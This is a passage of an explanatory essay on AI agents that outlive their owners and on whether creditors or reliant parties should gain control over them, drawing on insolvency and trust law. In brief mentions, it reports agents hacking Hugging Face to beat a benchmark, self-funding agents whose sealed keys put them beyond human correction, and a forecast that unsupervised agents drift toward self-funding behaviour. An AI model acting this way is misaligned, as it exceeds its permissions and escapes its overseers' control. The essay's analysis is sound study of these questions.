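# Should customers, creditors and counterparties direct an ownerless AI agent?

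## How an AI agent can lose its owner, and who is left relying on it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions over time, such as making payments, entering contracts and sending messages, without anyone approving each step. It normally acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. An agent is ownerless if it is still running but no reachable person or organisation owns or instructs it. Its principal may have died, gone out of business or lost the secret key that controls the agent, while it goes on serving customers, trading and running up debts.

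People deal with such an agent much as they do with a small firm. Customers pay in advance, suppliers give credit, and its mistakes sometimes cost strangers money. It is an open question how much influence, if any, these people should gain over the agent once its principal has gone, and older bodies of law suggest different answers. Insolvency law gives creditors considerable influence over a failed business. Trust law protects the people for whom someone else holds property but does not let them run it. Continuity rules for essential services such as energy put uninterrupted supply to customers first. A court that arrests a ship can sell it to pay those with claims against it, but the claimants do not get to run the ship. Under the old law of unowned things, a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it.

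### What a principal does for an agent

Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes an AI agent as a "while loop", a script that calls a large language model over and over. On each pass, the script gives the model some context (the task, recent events, stored notes), the model returns a next action, and the script carries it out, for example by sending an email or making a payment. One script can call several models, and many scripts can use the same model, so no single component is the agent. In practice, people rely on the script together with its stored memory, its accounts, and the money that pays for each pass of the loop.

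In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, Hu and Fangting (2026) say that a human principal funds an agent's wallet, arranges its computing, sets its objective and answers for the consequences. They also stress monitoring and correction, and a lack of these may take the longest to notice. A bookkeeping agent that nobody checks might produce accurate accounts for months, then start making unnoticed errors when a tax form changes or the supplier replaces its underlying model with a newer one. Hu and Fangting expect unsupervised agents to drift towards whatever behaviour keeps their money coming in. This forecast is reasonable, but they have no abandoned agent on which to test it.

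The owner's most important role for outsiders is to answer for harm. A customer can put up with an inattentive owner for a while, but an injured person with nobody to sue has no remedy from the first day.

### How the principal disappears

An agent most plainly loses its owner when the owner dies. These agents mostly keep their money in a cryptocurrency wallet, and whoever holds the wallet's private key, a long secret number often backed up as a list of words, controls the funds. Hu and Fangting point out that no key expires when its holder dies, and that nothing in the rules of a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep in step with no central operator, distinguishes a dead owner from a sleeping one. Losing the key while the owner is alive has the same effect on the agent. The owner still owns the agent, and may still have to answer for it, but can no longer give it instructions.

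A company can also disappear while its agent keeps running, if the directors walk away, the registrar strikes the company off, and an automatic payment keeps renewing the server. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online collective whose members vote on rules and spending through code on a blockchain. It can stop giving instructions without ever being wound up. If members lose interest and votes no longer reach the required turnout, the agent still has a principal on paper, but nobody directs it.

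Pearson adds some less innocent routes. People release agents on purpose. A creator may be in a country whose authorities will not cooperate, such as North Korea. A shell company may formally own the agent but offer no true defendant and no money to satisfy a judgment. One agent may also start another, which starts another, until nobody can connect the last one to a human being. Pearson calls all such agents "untethered", a wider category than "ownerless" because somebody stands behind a shell company and may be taking the profits. In that case, investigating who is behind the company is more urgent than finding a new controller for the agent.

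### Why the agent keeps running

Most agents would not keep running for long without their principals. An agent on an ordinary cloud account stops when the bank card paying for the account stops working. To continue, it needs money that it can spend without a human signature, a seller of computing who will accept that money, and some protection from the machine's owner. The best-documented system to combine these is Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a decentralised computing provider, launched on 25 December 2024.

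Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed it from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed core developers. In the design they describe, each agent begins by issuing its own cryptocurrency token, which speculators can buy. The proceeds go into a treasury, which the agent uses to pay for computing on Phala's network. Networks of this kind sell capacity to anyone with cryptocurrency, so an agent can also move between machines depending on price or availability.

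The agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that isolates code and data from the operating system and the machine's owner. It can generate its wallet key there, and the key never leaves. The host can cut the power to its machine, but neither the host nor the person who launched the agent can read the key, rewrite the agent or sign a payment in its place. The wallet is therefore closed to heirs and court officers as well as thieves, unless the builder provided a way in.

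An agent in this position stops only when it can no longer pay, and then it freezes. Hu and Fangting observe that anyone can restart it, even decades later, by adding funds to its wallet.

Spore.fun's rules let an agent breed once its token reached a market value of $500,000, and called for its destruction if it missed that target within a set period, such as 14 days. The original agent had thirteen descendants over four further generations, but by 18 May 2025 only the original was alive, with $114,072.45 in its wallet. A dead agent's remaining money was meant to go to a communal treasury according to Hu and Rong, but back to the parent agent according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). Neither rule sets aside money for outsiders the dead agent had left unpaid.

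Spore.fun was never truly ownerless. Its developers kept a kill switch that could end any agent, and they patched the launch procedure when automated traders were wiping out new tokens. The agents also depended for attention on the social network X, which caps accounts at 2,400 posts a day, requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its developer interface, and can suspend bots it judges manipulative. So each part of the process has worked in the open, but under human supervision. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, concludes that nobody has yet documented an agent that has moved its funds to a wallet only it controls and copied itself to a rented server, though the necessary technology exists.

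Earning enough to keep running may be the harder part. Spore.fun's money came from speculation in novelty tokens, which dries up quickly. *OpenLife* (2026), an experiment with long-running agents on their own budgets, recorded its first income outside assigned tasks on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a short book of essays one agent had compiled. An agent that already had paying customers when its owner disappeared would start from a much stronger position than the agents in either project, and many more people would depend on it.

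### Who takes over under present law

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own its wallet, owe money or appear in court. Pearson notes that agents cannot legally hold assets today and that a handful of US states have introduced bills to explicitly rule out legal personhood for AI. "The agent's money" and "the agent's debts" therefore legally belong to somebody else, ordinarily the principal. When the principal is gone, the general rules on estates, companies and ownerless property decide who takes the principal's place.

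| What happened | Who would normally take over | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The owner died | An executor, then the heirs | Nobody knows about the agent, or nobody has the key |
| The owner lost the key | Nobody, since the owner still owns it | The owner may have to answer for an agent beyond their command |
| The company failed or dissolved | A liquidator, or the state once the company is gone | The file closes before anyone notices that the agent exists |
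| The collective stopped voting | Often unclear | No officer to act, and members who are hard to identify |

A liquidator is one kind of officeholder, a neutral person who runs an insolvent estate under court supervision. The state is the last to take ownership. In England, for instance, property left by a dissolved company passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia* (ownerless goods).

Ordinary liability seems to work when an AI agent has an owner. About 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to beat a benchmark. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and Lopez, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Rights Institute, observes that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of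 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center borrow from medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation is accountable for them. In their scheme, safe systems with owners are Pomeranians and dangerous ones are pit bulls. Safe systems without owners are foxes, which people largely tolerate, and dangerous ones are wolves, which regulators should keep away from anything dangerous. An ownerless bookkeeping agent would presumably count as a fox, but tolerating it doesn't help a customer who has paid for a year of accounts.

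Fewer agents are truly ownerless than the number of dead owners and defunct companies would suggest. An agent is ownerless when nobody can trace a person or body behind it, or when the person they trace has no means of taking control. Hu and Fangting imagine an example of the second case, in which a family has a death certificate, a will and a court order but no address at which to serve them. The law in their story can determine who owns the agent, but this has no effect on what the agent does next. Their remedy is a fictional technical standard, ERC-42424, that would require every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir.

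Liability for debts that arise after the principal has gone is even less clear. A human agent's authority to bind someone generally ends when that person dies, or sometimes only once people learn of the death. It is hard to say how far that rule applies to software, and therefore whether a customer who signs up a month after the principal's death has a contract with the estate or with no one.

### Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

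Argentina's government has proposed a way around the personhood problem. In May 2026 it sent Congress a bill that would replace the general companies law, in force since 1972, and allow AI systems to run companies. One form, the automated company, would need no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. The other is a DAO whose governance depends on a technical protocol. The AI program would still not be a person. According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, the company would hold the rights, obligations and assets, and would be liable with those assets for harm its AI systems caused.

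The draft required more human involvement than the government's pitch implied. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), the most autonomous form of company would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. It would also need a human promoter, who sets the company up and has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

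The phrase "at formation" matters to creditors. On a plain reading, it covers what the company owes when it is formed, so a customer who pays in advance three years later would have to recover the money from the company's own assets. The academic proposal behind the bill, by the satellite entrepreneur Emiliano Kargieman, went further. Pessarini, in *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, an article for the news agency EFE, reports that the proposal included insurance, an off switch and a committee of humans who would share liability, and that critics faulted the bill for not specifying these measures.

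The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to the plan because removing a clearly accountable human creates the gap that company law exists to prevent. President Javier Milei answered that a defined legal category gives regulators a named structure to pursue instead of software operating out of sight. His argument has some force for an agent whose owner might vanish, since creditors would at least have a named debtor with a balance sheet. In August, though, the government gave way. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its bloc in the Senate, said that automated companies would need someone responsible for them, and iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that this could be a human being or a legal entity, with the wording still to come. If a legal entity is enough, an agent could still be left with no one responsible for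 it, because the responsible company can dissolve too.

None of this is law. The bill was in committee in late September, and iProfesional later described it as still before the Senate and open to change. It will probably not move before the new year. The government called Congress into special session from 1 to 31 December 2026, during which both chambers may take up only what is on the agenda, according to El Litoral's *Con Presupuesto y reforma electoral en la mira* (2026). The companies bill is not among the eleven items listed in Ámbito's *Presupuesto 2027, Súper RIGI, ley de Soberanía y más* (2026), so the government would first have to add it.

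### A bookkeeping agent with no owner

In a hypothetical case, a bookkeeping agent keeps accounts for small businesses. Its owner has vanished, and nobody has come forward to take over. The agent's wallet holds $90,000. A buyer would pay a further $30,000 for the service if it is still running with its customers and records intact, but nothing once it has been switched off.

Against that, the agent owes $200,000, in the loose sense that these debts arose from running it:

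| Claimant | Debt | How it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | $50,000 | A loan secured on the wallet |
| Computing host | $20,000 | Unpaid bills for the machines it runs on |
| 100 small-business customers | $60,000 | Bookkeeping paid for in advance, $600 each |
| Data supplier | $30,000 | Unpaid invoices |
| Injured stranger | $40,000 | Loss caused by an error of the agent's |

A claimant is anyone to whom the agent or its vanished owner owes something. The lender is a secured creditor, entitled to be paid first from a particular asset, here the wallet. The lender, host, supplier and customers are all counterparties, meaning each has a contract or trade with the agent. The stranger never agreed to deal with it.

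The customers have paid $60,000, but finishing the work they paid for would cost only $24,000, or $240 per customer. The agent owes them accounts, and they may care more about getting these on time than about a refund. Everyone else on the list wants money. Even if the buyer pays the full $30,000, the wallet and the sale together will come to only $120,000, which is not enough to satisfy everyone.

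### Claims and degrees of say

Every party in that table has a claim, which is a right to payment, service or compensation. A claim does not in itself include a right to give orders. Someone who has paid a builder for a kitchen can demand the kitchen or the money back, but cannot tell the builder which other jobs to take. Nobody needed to dwell on this difference while the bookkeeping agent had an owner to instruct it. Now the owner's instructions have stopped, but the claims remain. Putting the claimants in charge requires a separate argument, because a person can have an excellent claim and still be a poor choice to run the agent.

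Influence over the agent, or say, also comes in degrees. Suppose that someone proposes to sell the bookkeeping service to the buyer.

1. *To be informed.* Claimants learn of the offer, the wallet balance and the list of debts.
2. *To object.* They can argue against the sale, and whoever decides must hear them but may go ahead.
3. *To veto.* The sale cannot happen without their consent, though they cannot put another plan in its place.
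4. *To replace the controller.* They can remove whoever is running the agent, or install someone where there is nobody, and that person then decides.
5. *To give instructions.* They tell the agent to accept the offer, stop taking new customers or pay the host on Friday. This is what it means to direct an agent.

Different claimants could hold different degrees of control. One claimant could have a veto over selling the business but no say in which invoices to pay first. The lower degrees are easier to provide. Balances on many blockchains are public, so Hu and Rong could report Spore.fun's to the cent, but a public balance doesn't show unpaid invoices. Replacing the controller or giving instructions requires access to the agent. If its keys are in sealed hardware and its builder left no handover procedure, a claimant who wins either power in court will have no way to use it.

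People can also gain a say over an agent without anyone deciding that they should have it. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* describes how holders of a Spore.fun agent's token voted on the characteristics and purpose of its offspring. This gave investors something close to the fifth degree of say over the next generation. Others took a say without being given one. The agents stored every reply they received on X and drew on those replies when writing later posts, and Hu and Rong report that trolls found they could make an agent echo an insult by repeating it often enough. Those trolls had no claim on the agent and nothing at stake in it, but for a time they influenced its posts more than most of the people who had paid for its tokens did.

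## The case for creditor control, as in insolvency

The argument for letting creditors control an ownerless agent starts with the reason owners control firms. Workers, suppliers and lenders are owed fixed sums, and the owner keeps whatever is left, so the owner gains or loses each extra dollar the firm makes or loses. The party in this position is called the residual claimant. It has good reason to take care, because it bears the losses from bad decisions and keeps the gains from good ones.

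Insolvency changes who gains or loses when a firm's value changes. Suppose a firm owes $10 million and has $6 million. Its shareholders will get nothing unless it makes more than $4 million, and until then its creditors gain or lose every dollar. Since the creditors now have the owners' incentive, the argument goes, they should also have the owners' control. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted the premise in *North American Catholic v. Gheewalla* (2007). It held that the creditors of an insolvent company "take the place of the shareholders as the residual beneficiaries" of any increase in its value, though it gave them much less than control.

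Who the bookkeeping agent's residual claimant is depends on how much money is in its wallet. The lender is first in line for its $50,000. The host, the customers, the supplier and the injured stranger share what remains, with claims totalling $150,000. The next dollar goes to the lender if the wallet holds less than $50,000, to the other four groups if it holds between $50,000 and $200,000, and to the vanished owner's estate if it holds more. The wallet holds $90,000, so the argument favours control by the host, customers, supplier and stranger. The lender will collect in full whether or not the agent earns another dollar, so it has little reason to care about the next one.

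Thomas Jackson, a bankruptcy scholar, gave the reason for creditors to act as a group. As *The Creditors' Bargain Revisited* (2018) recounts, Jackson suggested in 1982 that corporate bankruptcy law is best understood as an implicit bargain among creditors, on the terms they would agree to if they could all meet beforehand. He thought they would choose a collective process over a race to grab assets, especially where the race might destroy a viable business. *Bankruptcy Minimalism* describes the same view more narrowly, saying that reorganisation law should deal with the problem of too many creditors facing a debtor with too few assets and otherwise leave people's rights unchanged.

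Some of Jackson's critics reply that creditors could set up a collective process by contract, and that the law should let them. This is plausible for a company with a few large lenders. It is much less plausible for the bookkeeping agent, because its customers paid only $600 each and the injured stranger never signed anything. Jackson's theory therefore fits the agent's creditors well, but it shows only that someone should run the agent on behalf of them all, not that any of them should direct it.

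### How creditors gain influence over a company

Large lenders get most of their influence from the loan contract. *Private Debt and the Missing Lever of Corporate Governance* (Baird and Rasmussen, 2006) reports that these contracts routinely run past a hundred pages. They are full of covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will behave, such as keeping cash receipts above a minimum or delivering audited accounts on time. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can demand the whole loan back at once, but lenders usually prefer to bargain. *Three Faces of Creditor-on-Creditor Aggression* explains that the lender excuses the broken promise in return for better terms, more control over the business, or both.

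The doughnut chain Krispy Kreme went through this in January 2005. It had breached its loan covenants by failing to deliver its third-quarter accounts, and it needed its banks to waive the breach. The banks' conditions included dismissing the chief executive, who had spent more than 25 years at the company. The replacement, a turnaround specialist, also continued to run what remained of Enron, the failed energy company. The share price rose on the news, although shareholders had not voted on any of these changes.

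Control over cash gives a lender still more influence. The clothing maker Warnaco's debt rose from $500 million to $1.5 billion in a single year, and it could then borrow only through a credit line secured on nearly everything it had, including incoming cash. It could then spend only with its banks' continuing approval. Baird and Rasmussen compare cutting off the cash to blowing up a machine on which one has lent money. A lender would rarely do it, because the lender would lose money too. The banks instead "suggested" that Warnaco hire a chief restructuring officer, and the board complied.

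Even the most powerful creditors have tended to hint rather than give orders, because giving orders carries legal risk. If a lender takes direct control of a company and uses that control for its own benefit, a court may rank its claim below those of other creditors. Other creditors have also sued lenders for keeping an insolvent company going while its losses grew.

Their influence usually grows once the company enters Chapter 11, the American procedure that lets an insolvent business keep trading while it works out a plan with its creditors under a judge's supervision. Managers normally stay in place, but they need cash, and whoever provides the rescue loan can attach conditions. Ayotte and Morrison (2009), in *Creditor Control and Conflict in Chapter 11*, studied 153 large bankruptcies from the second half of 2001. In 76% of them the company relied either on a rescue loan or on permission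 to spend cash over which a lender already had a claim. Among the rescue loans whose terms they could read, they found that:

- 72% set a line-by-line budget, and a company that strayed from any line by a significant margin, usually 5 to 15%, was in default.
- 85% let the lender seize its collateral after a default without going back to the judge for permission.
- 20% gave the lender a power of attorney, meaning the right to act in the company's name.
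- 17% required a sale.

Warnaco's rescue loan included a power of attorney that would have let the lender sell any of the company's assets after a default. This comes very close to directing the company, and Baird and Rasmussen remark that a creditor who can act as the debtor is no longer a creditor in the traditional sense. Deadlines are a less overt form of control. ABF Journal's *Inside Today's DIP Financing Landscape* describes lenders who require certain events to happen by certain dates, and who may call a default or foreclose if a deadline is missed.

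A judge must approve these loans, and the tests depend on how much the loan would disturb existing lenders. According to Jones Day's *New York Bankruptcy Court Approves Insider DIP Litigation Financing* (2026), a company must show that it reasonably tried and failed to borrow without giving security, though it need not ask every possible lender. If the new loan would rank ahead of an existing secured lender, the company must also get that lender's consent or protect the value of its claim. Judges sometimes refuse. Eckhardt, in *Court Opinion Review*, reports that Judge Lopez turned down a rescue loan for Ascend Elements over concerns that the money would go to a foreign entity outside the bankruptcy.

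Competition is a weaker check on rescue lenders than one might expect. In Ayotte and Morrison's sample, 54% of them were already the company's main lender. Miller (2026) finds in *Lessons from the Convergence of Corporate Restructurings* that outside lenders still rarely make offers, although they often compete to fund restructurings outside court, where the company pays them for bidding. Miller would let outsiders bid against an existing lender on better terms and reward those whose bids improve the deal. A rescue lender may also have other plans for the business. American Airlines lent TWA $200 million at 10% interest while trying to buy it. The loan gave American a view of TWA's books that rival bidders lacked. A rival bid still forced American to raise its cash offer by $242 million, but Baird and Rasmussen think courts should be suspicious of any rescue loan from the leading bidder.

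Ordinary creditors, who have no security and haven't made a rescue loan, mostly act through a creditors' committee. Its members are usually the largest unsecured creditors, who see confidential information, negotiate over the plan and argue before the judge. Ayotte and Morrison found that committees objected to something in 71% of the cases that had one. They objected most often to the hiring or pay of professionals such as lawyers (46%), then to the rescue loan (40%) and to sales of assets (37%). But a committee does not necessarily serve all the creditors it represents. In *Committee Capture*, Harner and Marincic (2011) write that committees have always been open to manipulation, conflict and self-interest.

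Creditors can also ask the judge to replace the managers with a trustee. Baird and Rasmussen say that powerful lenders no longer bother, because their contracts already let them press for new management. Under a rescue loan to the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie, the appointment of a trustee counted as a default, presumably because a trustee would have been harder to influence than the managers. Ayotte and Morrison found that 70% of chief executives had lost their jobs in the two years before bankruptcy, against about 45% at Fortune 500 companies over a comparable period. Lenders may not have caused all of this extra turnover, since shareholders also replace the heads of failing companies.

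These figures come from the high point of lender control. Buccola, in *Sponsor Control*, argued in 2023 that it had since weakened because loan terms had loosened and private equity funds owned most large companies in distress. Such owners keep their influence long after their shares have lost most of their value. They do well if the company recovers and have little left to lose if it doesn't, so they stall. In late 2017, the bonds of the pet-supplies retailer PetSmart traded as if it were insolvent. *Bankruptcy Hardball* points out that, in the textbook account, the board should have improved the business or filed for bankruptcy for its creditors' benefit, but it did neither.

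Some changes have increased creditors' influence. Ellias and de Fontenay (2025) list stronger covenants among the attractions of private credit, in which a company borrows from an investment fund instead of a bank or the bond market. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Debt Investors Are Influencing Corporate Governance* reports that changes since the 2007–2008 financial crisis have given lenders more ways to influence companies. It seems clear that control doesn't pass to creditors just because a company is insolvent. They get it if they bargained for it beforehand, or if the company needs their money now.

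Control also doesn't reliably go to the creditors with the residual claim. In Ayotte and Morrison's sample, secured debts exceeded the value of the company's assets in only 22% of cases, and the secured lenders were roughly the residual claimants only in those cases. In another 67%, the company had secured debt but enough assets to cover it, so any additional dollar of value belonged to someone else. The lenders with the strongest contracts were often in the position of the bookkeeping agent's lender, who can collect in full and leave.

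### What directors owe to creditors

Creditors without strong contracts have to rely on the duties of the people in charge. The leading British case is the Supreme Court's *BTI 2014 LLC v Sequana SA* (2022). In May 2009 the directors of a company, AWA, paid a dividend of €135 million to its only shareholder, Sequana. AWA was still solvent, but it might one day have to pay for pollution, and nobody knew how much. AWA went into insolvent administration in October 2018. BTI, which had acquired AWA's legal claims, sued the directors for failing to consider creditors' interests.

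All five judges rejected the claim because a real risk of insolvency at some future date was not enough. They agreed that directors must consider creditors' interests once a company is insolvent or close to it, or once an insolvent liquidation or administration is probable. The majority added that this duty arises only if the directors know, or ought to know, of the company's position. Directors must then weigh creditors' interests against shareholders', giving creditors more weight as the company's finances worsen. This follows the residual-claimant argument, and once an insolvent liquidation or administration is inevitable, creditors' interests come first because shareholders no longer have a stake worth protecting. The duty concerns creditors as a general body, and no single creditor can insist on special treatment. Directors owe it to the company, not to the creditors.

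Delaware law draws a sharper line, at insolvency. The directors of a solvent company, however shaky its finances, still owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Once the company is insolvent, creditors may sue the directors on its behalf for mismanaging it, but not directly for breach of a duty owed to the creditors.

The creditor in *Gheewalla* held radio frequency licences that a company called Clearwire had agreed to acquire, as part of a deal worth more than $24.3 million to several licence holders. The market for such licences collapsed in 2002, and Clearwire ran out of money. The creditor sued three Clearwire directors who worked for Goldman Sachs, Clearwire's main source of funds, claiming that they had run the company for Goldman's benefit. It chose to sue only on its own behalf, and lost.

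The court gave two reasons that matter for an ownerless agent. First, bad management harms creditors only by reducing the company's value, so the claim belongs to the company, and whatever a creditor recovers on its behalf is available to everyone. Second, a direct duty to each creditor would conflict with the duty to get the most value for all of them, because directors must be free to bargain hard with individual creditors. Whoever ran the bookkeeping agent would need the same freedom, for example to refuse the data supplier immediate payment of its $30,000 without being sued for disloyalty.

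Ordinary creditors therefore rarely give orders, even in insolvency law, the branch of law that takes their interests most seriously. They can receive information, vote on a plan, object in court, and sue on the company's behalf. They sometimes have a veto, and they can seek to replace whoever controls the company, for example by petitioning for a liquidator or trustee. The managers or an officeholder still run the business day to day. A rescue lender with a power of attorney can give instructions, but only after a default and under a loan that a judge has approved.

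### When the residual claimants prefer a bad gamble

Handing control to residual claimants raises a difficulty even on the argument's own terms. Suppose no buyer has appeared for the bookkeeping service. Closing the agent now would pay out the $90,000 in its wallet, while continuing to trade would end with either $150,000 or $20,000, with even odds.

| | Total | Lender | Other creditors |
|---|---|---|---|
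| Close now | $90,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Trade on, and it goes well | $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Trade on, and it goes badly | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Trade on, on average | $85,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |

Trading on is worth $5,000 less on average, but the other creditors gain $10,000 from it while the lender loses $15,000. If the other creditors were in control and considered only their own money, they would choose to trade on, because they collect everything above $50,000 if it goes well and the lender bears most of the loss if it goes badly.

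The same mistake can occur with other figures. If the bad result stays at $20,000, the other creditors prefer to gamble whenever the good result exceeds $130,000, but the gamble is worth taking for everyone together only above $160,000. Between those amounts, they would choose to trade on when closing was better. Near the bottom of that range, the gamble would leave everyone together about $15,000 worse off on average than closing.

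Putting the lender in charge would lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose now that the $30,000 buyer may still come forward, but the sale will take two months, during which an error or a lost customer could cost the agent money. A sale would raise the other creditors' share from $40,000 to $70,000. Because the lender would get $50,000 whether the agent was sold or switched off, and would run some risk by waiting, it would switch the agent off today.

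Ayotte and Morrison found signs of this bias in real cases. Companies were significantly more likely to end in a sale when their assets more than covered the secured lenders' claims than when those lenders could expect a shortfall or there was no secured debt. This fits the theory that well-covered lenders want a quick exit while unsecured creditors would rather wait. But some of the quick sales may have been good ones, and Ayotte and Morrison say they cannot measure how much value the conflict destroyed.

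Baird and Rasmussen are less worried, arguing that lenders in large cases usually end up owning the company, as Warnaco's did when they received 96% of its new shares, and so share in any recovery. They also point to investors who buy junior loans and agree in advance to vote as the senior lender directs, which they would be unlikely to do if the senior lender routinely destroyed value. These are good points about lenders who expect a shortfall, but the bookkeeping agent's lender doesn't expect one and would not end up owning anything.

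The better reply to the gambling problem is that insolvency law has ways to limit it. The $90,000 is cash the lender has a claim on, so in Chapter 11 nobody could spend it without the lender's consent or a judge's approval, and the judge would require protection for the lender's interest. Suppose the other creditors therefore had to cover the lender's $30,000 shortfall if continuing to trade went badly. They would then either gain $100,000 or lose $30,000, an average gain of $35,000, so they would rather close and take $40,000. Covenants and budgets also limit gambling, because they stop a plan before the money is gone. A creditors' committee can object when the lender pushes for a hasty sale.

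This reply largely succeeds for big companies, but cost is a serious problem for the bookkeeping agent. The median publicly traded company in Ayotte and Morrison's sample had $98 million in assets when it filed, about a thousand times what the agent's wallet holds, and even there committees complained most often about professional fees. Lawyers for a lender, a committee and an officeholder could use up $90,000 very quickly.

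### What remains when there is no board

Creditors lack most of their usual means of influencing an ownerless agent. Directors owe the duties in *Sequana* and *Gheewalla* to a company, and the agent is neither a director nor a company. If the company that owned the agent still exists on paper, its absent directors may still owe those duties. Creditors might then recover money from the directors, but this would not give anyone control of the agent.

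Creditors' pressure also works only if someone will give way to it. Krispy Kreme's banks got what they wanted because a board read their terms and feared the alternative. The bookkeeping agent might well act on the lender's emailed demand to stop taking new customers, but an agent that acts on creditors' emails would probably act on other people's too, much as Spore.fun's agents let trolls steer them. A rescue loan also needs someone to sign it and keep to the budget.

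If sealed hardware keeps the lender out of the wallet, the computing host probably has the most practical power of any creditor. It is owed only $20,000 but can cut off the machine. That threat is as crude as the threat to cut off Warnaco's cash, because switching off the agent would end the bookkeeping and any chance of a sale. An agent that rents its computing on an open network might also move to another host.

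Owners started 95% of the bankruptcies that Ayotte and Morrison studied. An ownerless agent has no owners to do this, so creditors would have to ask a court themselves to appoint an officeholder to take charge of the estate or company behind it. Much of the ordinary insolvency process could then work, with the officeholder reporting to creditors, hearing their objections, and facing removal for doing the job badly. The argument for creditor influence is in one way stronger here than in a normal insolvency, because there are no managers hoping to keep their jobs and no shareholders trying to delay.

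A committee would still need a different make-up from the usual one. If it consisted of the largest unsecured creditors, its members would be the injured stranger, the data supplier and the host, who together hold $90,000 of the $150,000 in unsecured claims. The customers as a group have the largest claim, $60,000, but none of them has more than $600 at stake, so they would need their own representative.

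The argument also doesn't cover every ownerless agent, because some may be solvent. If the wallet held $300,000, every creditor could expect payment in full, and any further dollar would go to the owner's heirs or, if there were none, the state. The creditors would then be in the lender's position, with nothing to gain from good management and some reason to want the agent switched off quickly. They would have a right to payment, but the residual-claimant argument would give them no claim to control. Without a full list of the agent's debts, it may be hard to tell whether the agent is solvent.

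Some of the protection could be in place before the owner disappears. Baird and Rasmussen describe how venture capital contracts transfer control of a start-up when it misses an objective milestone, such as a cash-flow target or a set number of customers by a fixed date. A lender could require an agent's builder to put a similar trigger in its code. If the wallet fell below $60,000, say, or no authorised person had signed in for 30 days, the agent would stop making new commitments and pass control to an officeholder whom the parties had named in advance. This would work without a board or hints. But it would mainly protect creditors with enough at stake to negotiate for it. In the bookkeeping agent's case, that means the lender, who already expects payment in full.

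## The case for protecting reliant parties without letting them give orders, as in a trust

Insolvency law gives influence to people with money at stake, on the theory that the risk of loss will make them careful. In a trust, by contrast, the person with the most at stake usually decides nothing and relies on terms that the trustee must follow and a court will enforce.

Suppose a grandmother wants to pay for her grandson's education. She transfers $50,000 to her sister and signs a document requiring the sister to spend it on his school and university fees. The bank treats the money as the sister's, but she may not spend it on herself. If she does, the grandson can ask a court to make her repay it from her own money.

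In legal terms, the grandmother is the settlor, her sister is the trustee and the grandson is the beneficiary. The Manitoba Law Reform Commission describes a trust as separating control of property from enjoyment of it. Settlors often give the trustee discretion over matters such as which grandchildren to help and by how much. A settlor who hasn't kept a power to change the terms has no further say, and the trust continues after the settlor's death. Trust law has therefore long dealt with a problem that ownerless agents also pose: what to do with instructions when nobody can ask the person who gave them.

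### What beneficiaries can do

Beneficiaries can usually find out what the trustee is doing. According to vLex's *Beneficiaries' Rights To The Disclosure Of Trust Documents*, an English court held in *Armitage v Nurse* (1998) that trustees owe beneficiaries core duties, including a duty to account for how they have run the trust, and that an arrangement without these duties is not a trust.

The leading case on how much trust information beneficiaries can see is the Privy Council's *Schmidt v Rosewood Trust* (2003), an appeal from the Isle of Man. Vitali Schmidt, a senior director of the Russian oil company Lukoil, died unexpectedly in 1997 without a will, and his son Vadim began tracing his assets. Two Isle of Man trusts had received more than $105 million, and Vadim got about $14.6 million as administrator of his father's estate. He also obtained some partly redacted documents through a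 court order, but said they raised more questions than they answered. He asked the trustee for full accounts.

Under the traditional view, beneficiaries could see trust documents because the documents in some sense belonged to them. Vadim had no fixed share of either trust. Mr Justice Briggs explained in the High Court case *Breakspear & Ors v Ackland & Anor* (2008) that the Privy Council instead based access on the court's power to supervise trusts, so owning a share is neither necessary nor sufficient to see the documents. No beneficiary can demand documents as of right. A judge weighs the request against confidentiality and may order the trustee to release only part of a document.

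For more than 150 years, English courts have also let trustees keep their reasons to themselves, asking whether they used their discretion honestly and fairly. Judges have worried that explanations would embitter families and discourage people from serving as trustees. These worries carry little weight for a bookkeeping agent, whose logs could let customers see why it made each payment. A judge would have better reason to keep other customers' accounts confidential.

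A beneficiary can sue a trustee who breaks the trust's terms, and whatever the trustee repays normally goes back into the trust for all the beneficiaries. Beneficiaries can also ask a court to remove the trustee and appoint another. Many American states have adopted versions of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that bars a court from removing a trustee at the beneficiaries' request if removal would conflict with a "material purpose" of the trust. The New Hampshire Bar News' *Probate Litigation* (2011) points out that the code does not define this phrase.

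### Why beneficiaries cannot give orders

In *In Re Brockbank* (1948), all the beneficiaries were adults and agreed on who should be the new trustee. The remaining trustee, who had the power to appoint one, chose somebody else. Mr Justice Vaisey refused to intervene, reasoning that a power is no longer discretionary if other people can dictate its use. In 1996 Parliament let unanimous beneficiaries choose new trustees in many cases, but they still cannot tell the trustees how to use their other discretions.

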